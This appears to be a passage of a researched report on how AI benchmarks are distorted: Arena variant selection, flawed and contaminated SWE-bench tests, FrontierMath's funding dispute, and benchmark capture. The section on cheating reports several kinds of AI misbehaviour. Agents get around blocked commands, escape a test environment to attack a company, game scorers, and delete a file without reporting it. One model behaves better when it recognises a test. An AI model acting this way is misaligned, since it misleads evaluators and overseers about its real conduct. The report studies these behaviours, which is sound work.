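Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. An extra 20 points would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%, but can still move it up several places. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

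A company's variants will usually differ in quality too. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10, the measured ratings will have a standard deviation of about 22, and the best of 27 will score about 45 points above the average variant. Roughly 36 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and 9 are luck. Singh and colleagues also tested this, with two versions of a larger Cohere model that both seemed good enough to release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, a bigger gap than luck alone would usually produce.

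*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable on the size of the effect. Its summary of the simulations reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from twenty. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants should never reduce the expected maximum rating. To gain 100 points from ten variants, the variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the ordinary error in the Arena's ratings.

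### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this objection too, pointing out that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on a spread that the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above gives about 14, so LMArena's figure is believable if the variants are equally good. The response also argues that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the 17-point difference between them was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't count against the argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, because a company can exploit noise by picking the higher score.

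Some of the disputed counts differ because of how open models are defined. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and said the true figure was 40.9%. The lower number covers only fully open-source models and excludes open-weight ones such as Llama. In the published paper, 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, a total of 38.6%. By either side's figures, proprietary models got about 60%.

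The organisers denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and big laboratories submitted more because they built more. They also said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That would mean only three to five for OpenAI, which Singh and colleagues had named among the main beneficiaries. But Cohere says it had never tested privately before this study, so those nine models don't show that it knew about the option earlier.

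LMArena also said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024. The LMSYS rules did allow companies to test unreleased models anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw. They didn't mention testing dozens of variants at once, and LMArena promised to add this to the rules. LMArena said Google and OpenAI got extra contests because the site showed the best models more often to make it more enjoyable to use.

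The organisers also objected that the training experiment proved nothing about the Arena itself because it used ArenaHard, which has a fixed set of requests and a language model as its judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation was measured on models that mostly hadn't been trained for the test, and it might be weaker for one that had. The objection is therefore fair when applied to the 112% figure, but training on voters' requests probably still helps a model win their votes.

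The Arena answered the central complaint by saying that it published a score only for the model a company released, so companies could not simply report their highest result. Willison found this answer disappointing. A company can follow this rule by testing 27 variants and releasing the winner, and the public never learns about the other 26. The Arena had also not always kept to the rule, since the experimental Maverick had just appeared on the leaderboard without being released.

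LMArena had a stronger argument, which was that new votes dilute the effect of early luck. Visitors keep voting after a model's release, and the luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones. In the example with 27 equal variants, the winner is overrated by 20 points after 1,200 votes. Another 1,200 votes would cut the excess to about 10 points, and by 12,000 votes in total it would be down to 2. If the Arena discarded the pre-release votes, the excess would disappear at once. Until then, however, it had added privately tested models to the leaderboard once they had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. A company could therefore announce a lucky score on launch day, when it would get the most attention.

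Fresh votes don't remove the other 36 points in the example with unequal variants, because new voters like the same things as the old ones. A variant that won because of its long, cheerful answers will keep winning. LMArena maintains that any sizeable boost requires a substantial improvement in the model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This holds if "best" means the model that Arena visitors prefer, which may be close to what a company building a general chatbot wants. Someone who needs a model to check contracts would have less reason to care about those visitors' preferences.

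### New rules and paying customers

On 27 May, LMArena (2025) issued rules that openly allowed companies to test multiple variants. If a company tested more than ten at once, the Arena would mark the winner's score "provisional" until the winner had received 2,000 votes after release. A company could test exactly ten without getting the label, even though testing ten gives three-quarters of the advantage of testing 27. The Arena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the leaderboard.

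Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) drops the threshold of ten. Any model tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and the Arena removes the score if the released model differs from the tested one. This requirement addresses what happened with Llama 4. The policy has become less generous with data, promising only "a fraction" of what the site collects.

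The Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these protections but still lets companies test several variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to limit how many variants a company could test at once, suggesting three, and to publish every score permanently. Willison wanted a footnote beside each top model showing how many variants its maker had tried and how they had scored. The Arena's published rules require none of these measures. Readers can now find out that a score is preliminary, but not whether the company tested only that model or chose it as the best of 27 variants.

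The Arena's finances have changed more than its rules. In 2024 LMSYS said the project was funded by gifts of money and computing credits with "no strings attached". The project became a company and raised $100 million in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the second round, which LMArena (2026) announced in January.

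The company began selling evaluations in September 2025. By June 2026 its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, though The Next Web notes that this figure depends on customers' monthly usage. The customers include AI laboratories, and Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use the company's evaluations to refine their models. The Arena is therefore no longer an independent evaluator in the strict sense of one neither owned nor paid by the developers whose models it tests.

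There is no evidence that a customer has bought a better rank, and the leaderboard would be worth little to its investors if people stopped trusting it. Private testing also began before the Arena had anything to sell, so revenue can't explain why it started. But the company now earns money by helping developers learn what voters like, and it ranks the same developers by how well they please those voters. If it published every variant's score, the public would see its customers' failures.

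## How the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Votes on Chatbot Arena measure what people like. Code seems easier to judge, because a program can run it and check whether it works. Academic researchers used this method in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether language models can fix problems in real software. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, and scores on it became a standard sales figure. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited these scores to show their models' progress.

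In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other AI developers to stop too. It had found that the tests rejected correct work and that leading models had seen some of the answers. A month later METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed that the tests also accepted a lot of work that the software's own developers would have rejected.

### How the test works

The tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects hosted on GitHub. Users file an "issue" there to report a bug or ask for a feature. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers, the developers in charge of it, decide whether to merge the change.

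Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue that somebody has already resolved. An AI agent, meaning a model that can open files, run commands and work over many steps, receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent changes the code, and the grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group already passes and is run again to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

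The tests came with the original human fix and were written to check that particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests in the original benchmark therefore rejected valid fixes, and that many issues were too vague to specify what the tests required. To make the Verified subset, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

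In early 2025, the best models solved at most about half of the benchmark's tasks. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

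In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the issue didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, require a function named `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name will fail. In another 26, the tests were too broad. For example, the original fix for a task in SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three issues. The tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

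OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the total. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of faulty tasks at between 5% and 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record was already close to that. MMLU has a similar ceiling of about 93% because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

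A model can score above such a ceiling by guessing what the hidden tests require, or by remembering it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. According to its written reasoning, the model remembered that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, and included it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. The model may have solved some of them by lucky guesses, since programmers often name things predictably.

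OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question three models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue. Given only the ID of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the problem and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for them.

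This is convincing evidence that models had seen some of the answers, but it is little help in estimating how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure during training goes further than the published examples support.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified but 45.9% on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, with the same harness. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* concludes from this gap that half of the model's apparent skill on Verified was leakage. That doesn't follow, because the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also longer and harder.

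An agent can also find the answer during the test. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes agents that looked up newer versions of the projects, which already contained the fix. Engineers can't do this with a new bug because nobody has written the fix yet. Testers can block such searches, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

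### What OpenAI gained from each step

OpenAI both created the Verified subset and later declared it no longer useful. Creating it in 2024 gave the company a widely used coding test whose contents it had chosen. Removing impossible tasks tends to raise every company's score, so the subset made AI models in general look better. But OpenAI also had a reason to want accurate results, because it used the benchmark to track risky abilities under its safety policy.

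By 2026 OpenAI had little to lose by dropping the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the 80.9% record, and Anthropic's models had led for most of the benchmark's history, according to METR. The audit therefore discredited a comparison that OpenAI was losing, which may help explain when OpenAI went looking for faults. The faults are real nonetheless, and anyone can compare the published examples with the original code on GitHub. Some of the most damaging examples came from OpenAI's own model.

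OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. As Tessl describes, researchers at Scale AI had built it with 1,865 tasks, some from private code. On the 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 faulty tasks, and a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249.

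If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some faults make a task easier. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A model's score may therefore include unfinished work. It may also leave out correct work, and the total doesn't show how far these errors cancel out.

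The second audit is more credible because it embarrassed OpenAI, which had publicly recommended SWE-bench Pro. Both audits end by calling for new benchmarks that experts write for the purpose. OpenAI already produces such tests, so it may have more influence over whatever replaces the public benchmarks.

### What maintainers would reject

Even a flawless set of tests checks only whether code works. Maintainers also care whether other people can read it and whether it follows the project's conventions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to merge them. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

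The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR told them that the changes had passed automatic tests, and asked them to overlook that the agents hadn't written new tests. METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary.

METR adjusted the models' results by dividing them by the 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. On average, the five models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged changes for about 21% of the tasks, or roughly 31% after the adjustment. They therefore rejected about 63% of the changes that had passed, or about 43% by the adjusted figures. METR describes the rejected share as "roughly half".

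The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Allowing for it, the adjusted rejection rate could be anywhere from about a third to just over half.

Many of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 was notably worse than Anthropic's models in this respect. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the project, and some didn't fix the original problem at all, even though they had passed every test.

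METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a failed change for only one issue. This result and OpenAI's finding that the tests often reject correct work can both be true, because a change can fail an unfair test and still be bad. OpenAI picked out tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests were fair, while METR asked whether a particular change was good enough to merge.

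The study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer objects. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' verdicts improved about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depended heavily on which models were included. METR had no obvious reason to want low scores, since the finding weakens the simplest interpretation of its own best-known measure of AI progress, which also relies mainly on software tasks that a program can grade.

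### A benchmark that asks whether the code is good enough to merge

Paid maintainers take a long time to read every change, so in FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, they write down their standards in advance. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change, and put more than 40 hours of work into each task. The grader combines hidden tests with criteria such as style and adherence to the project's conventions.

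Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses harder tasks from more projects, including security fixes and work to make programs faster. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. A change scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points, so the score is not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would accept. If half of a model's changes fail a blocking criterion and the other half earn 90% of the points, the model scores 45%, although maintainers might have merged half of its changes.

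When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared. Cognition's October results compare six older models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
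| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Cognition sells coding agents such as Devin, and its own model, SWE-2, is in the table. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that the model scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost. Six weeks later, SWE-2 fell from third to last among these six models under the new version of FrontierCode. Cognition published that result, so it probably wasn't trying to flatter its own product.

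SWE-2 may have done better on the old version because Cognition could follow its score while developing the model. But scores for models from three other companies fell by almost as much, so harder tasks probably explain most of the drop. Cognition also has a broader interest in a hard benchmark, because low scores support the case for buying a product built around the models. In its announcement, it says that experience with Devin shows AI software engineering is "far from solved". Cognition also runs the tests itself, and Epoch AI labels the earlier version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

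### Models that cheat more often

An agent that can't solve a task may still score well through reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. NIST traces reward hacking to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for results. If a training task has a loophole, the reward can teach a model to use it. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to fool the automatic scorer.

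The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker gives each model's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

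Such differences can distort comparisons on an automatically graded test. Suppose two models can each solve 50% of the tasks without cheating. When stuck, one cheats 1% of the time and the other 60%, and half of these cheating attempts fool the grader. The first model scores 50.25% and the second scores 65%, even though the second is no better at engineering.

Gray Swan's rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because a model's tendency to cheat depends on the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much narrower range from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity runs, with 475 runs per model. The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to look for cheating can miss cases. Gray Swan's estimates are also imprecise. Its estimate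 for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That range is too wide to separate the model from many others with similar rates, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates on the list is far larger than the uncertainty.

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that nobody can train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it distinguishes cheating from initiative correctly.

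The wording of a task can decide that question. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its own ability at chess, and the model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games.

Models may also cheat less when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. The experiment was small and quick, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if the effect is general, a low cheating rate on a public tracker could partly reflect a model's skill at recognising tests.

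*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can record whenever an agent takes one. No person or other model has to spot the cheating, but the method counts only the shortcuts that the tester thought to plant.

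## FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark funded by a company it tests

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from public websites, so models could be trained on the answers before being tested. Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, which it announced in November 2024, to prevent this. It paid mathematicians to write difficult new problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished. In January 2025 Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, which many of the mathematicians hadn't known.

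### How the benchmark works

The first full version had 350 problems from most major branches of modern mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

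During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that produces its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The grader runs this program for up to 30 seconds and awards a point if the answer is right. Testing is cheap because nobody has to read a proof, but a model can earn the point without a complete argument. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone with valid solutions that relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

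Epoch AI published twelve problems as samples and kept the rest secret to keep them out of models' training data. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. These precautions protect a benchmark from accidental leaks, but not from a developer who receives the problems directly.

### Who paid and who knew

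The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

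Epoch AI also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark" but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

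In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the change. Its author believed that even some of the paper's named authors hadn't known who was paying. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". In the comments on the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the funding.

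Epoch AI's early explanations didn't entirely agree. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented the group from disclosing who funded the benchmark. Epoch AI later added that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it didn't name OpenAI. It had told only some of them.

The statements about a held-out set were harder to reconcile. Besiroglu said that a set of problems OpenAI had not seen let Epoch AI check results independently. But Elliot Glazer, the group's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it. The later statement described 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, rightly complained that the messages had been "muddled". When OpenAI announced o3's score, no outsider could check it against problems that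 were new to the company.

Epoch AI has confirmed the payment, the ownership, the access and the delay in disclosing them. Some people suspected that OpenAI had used the problems to raise o3's score. Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch AI to get this in writing, but one of the contributing mathematicians replied that even a written promise would be hard to check.

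A company can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Its researchers could try ten training methods on small models, test each model on FrontierMath and continue with the method whose model scores best. The problems never enter the training data, but the company has still used them to choose a method, which rivals without access can't do. OpenAI researchers also said they hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all. Glazer personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

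### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

When OpenAI announced o3, its research chief Mark Chen said that other models scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing on each problem. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) and a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana report that Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3 to the public.

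The difference has several innocent explanations. The models weren't the same. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was different. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. OpenAI's result may have come from the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290.

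The choice of problems could explain only part of the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, the released model would have scored about 16% on that set, or 22% if it had also solved the ten public samples from the first three tiers. Differences in the model or its settings probably explain the rest.

OpenAI published both a higher and a lower figure in December, as ARC Prize later did for GPT-6 Astra. The lower one matched what Epoch AI later found. Chen gave the higher one on the livestream and it became the headline, so OpenAI's interest again affected which figure people remembered.

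The 10% score is also evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI's model had memorised the solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far higher than either 10% or 25%. The low score doesn't rule out that OpenAI used the benchmark to choose between training methods, which would have had a smaller effect on the score.

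### Problems that OpenAI had never seen

Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, allowed a more direct test of whether access helped OpenAI's models. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If access had helped, the model should have done better on the 28. GPT-5 Pro had earlier solved eight problems over two runs, and Epoch AI counted five of these among the 20.

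Epoch AI correctly concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, but the result doesn't show that access gave no advantage. The withheld problems and the 28 the company could access may not have been equally hard. If they had been, the model would have done at least this much better on the withheld problems by luck only about 2% of the time. The withheld problems were therefore probably easier for the model, which could have hidden a modest benefit from access to the other 28. Testing a model from a rival company without access on both sets would help show how much easier the withheld problems are.

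The test also used a version of Tier 4 with many mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI released a new version in June, with 135 problems corrected and twelve removed. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the errors affected 42% of the benchmark.

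The audit found far more errors than Epoch AI had expected. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and conservatively assumed a rate of 10%. At the time, 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and errors in the benchmark probably accounted for some of the rest. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery, because few outside mathematicians could check the answers. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement.

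### From under 2% to 94%

| Date | Model | Score | Problems | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models then available | Under 2% | First set | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o3, before release | Over 25% | Probably 180 | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | About 10% | 290 | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Tier 4, old version | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Tiers 1–3, corrected | Epoch AI |
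| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Tier 4, corrected | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Tier 4, corrected | OpenAI |

Epoch AI found that the best score for 2025 was 40.7%, almost exactly what the median forecaster had expected. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, since the problems, the harness and the error rate all changed, but corrected errors can't explain a rise from under 2% to over 90%.

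OpenAI's access to the commissioned problems cannot explain Claude Fable 5's score, because the model's developer, Anthropic, has no such access. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the model scored 13 points higher on Tier 4 than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That lead amounts to only about five of the 41 unpublished problems left in Tier 4, too few to say confidently which model was better at mathematics. But Anthropic had reached at least the same level as OpenAI without ever seeing the answers, which OpenAI owned.

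The early doubts therefore matter mainly for the first few months. People who took the 25% score in December 2024 as a measure of what a soon-to-be-released product could do were misled, whatever caused the gap. It would also have been wrong to dismiss the whole advance as cheating, because even 10% was at least five times the earlier record. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on Tier 4 corresponded to 40 of 41 problems, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish the best models any more.

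### What Epoch AI changed

In its January 2025 statement, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors before they joined a project about industry funding and access to their work, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems, and links to a statement on conflicts of interest. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results regardless. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although technical faults affected eight of the 48 attempts.

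Epoch AI also strengthened its held-out set. It had planned to withhold the solutions, but not the questions, for 50 of the original 300 problems, or 17%. A company that has the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for 42% of the unpublished problems. A developer could still record the questions whenever its model runs on its servers. To reduce this risk, Epoch AI tested one DeepSeek model through a different hosting company.

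The commercial arrangement continues, and OpenAI still has its exclusive access. Commenters had asked for binding commitments, but the public promises Epoch AI made in January 2025 are not legally binding.

Some of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks avoid the problem differently, by using unsolved questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems whose solutions a computer can check. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates to September 2026, has 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open the month before. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a language that a computer can check. A sponsor can't see the answers in advance because there are none. It could still work on the questions before the test, but any solution would be a real mathematical result.

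### An economic model of benchmark capture

Epoch AI went to an AI company for funding because good benchmarks are expensive and their benefits are widely shared. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats this as a standard public-goods problem. Customers, regulators and researchers all gain from an accurate test, but its maker can't charge most of them, so private makers spend too little on it. A company that sells models has a stronger reason to pay for a test, but it also has a reason to influence the result.

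Esposito and Zhang describe that company's profit as

Profit = R(s) − C(q, b) − K(l)

Here R(s) is what the company earns from its benchmark score s, through sales, reputation or easier regulation. The company can spend effort q on improving the model and effort b on gains that apply only to the benchmark, and C is the cost of both. K(l) is the cost of effort l spent influencing what the benchmark tests.

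Suppose a model solves 60% of algebra problems and 40% of geometry problems, so it scores 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If the company persuades the benchmark's makers to use three algebra problems for every geometry problem, the score rises to 55%, though the model is no better. Leaving geometry out altogether would raise it to 60%. If each extra point is worth $1 million, the company gains by paying up to $5 million for the three-to-one mix, and if each is worth $10 million, up to $50 million. The incentive grows with the value of a point and with how easily the makers are persuaded.

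In the model, a higher score benefits a company even when quality hasn't changed. That assumption is weaker if customers try products before they buy. The model also has no penalty for getting caught, although the FrontierMath affair damaged trust in both organisations. The formula alone can't predict how a company will divide its effort between q and b, because Esposito and Zhang don't specify how much each adds to the score. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) analyses that division more fully, using a theory economists developed for managers' bonuses. The harm from a single score depends on how far the test items differ from what users value, how much easier some items are to improve on than others, and how noisy the results are.

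FrontierMath fits the model only partly. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but the complaints were about access and secrecy, and nobody in the dispute showed that the company had steered the choice of topics. Comparing many benchmarks with and without industry sponsors would test the model better. If capture is common, a sponsor's AI systems should rank higher on the benchmarks it paid for than on independent benchmarks of the same subject, and this advantage should be larger where more money depends on the score.

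*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) outlines a study of benchmark sponsorship but doesn't carry it out. It does simulate evaluators that depend on the revenue of the companies they test. In two runs, published scores moved slightly further from what they were meant to reflect, by about 0.01 on the simulation's scale. Two simulation runs are very weak evidence about real evaluators.

Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark makers keep live test questions secret but publish who governs the benchmark, how they select the experts who write it and how they check for contamination. They also want benchmarks to be independent of the companies whose models they test. In 2024 Epoch AI kept FrontierMath's questions secret but did not disclose that one of those companies funded it. The recommendations are sensible, but Esposito and Zhang's case for spending more on expert question writers relies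 on pay data from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and would benefit if benchmark makers followed the advice.

### What benchmark authors gain

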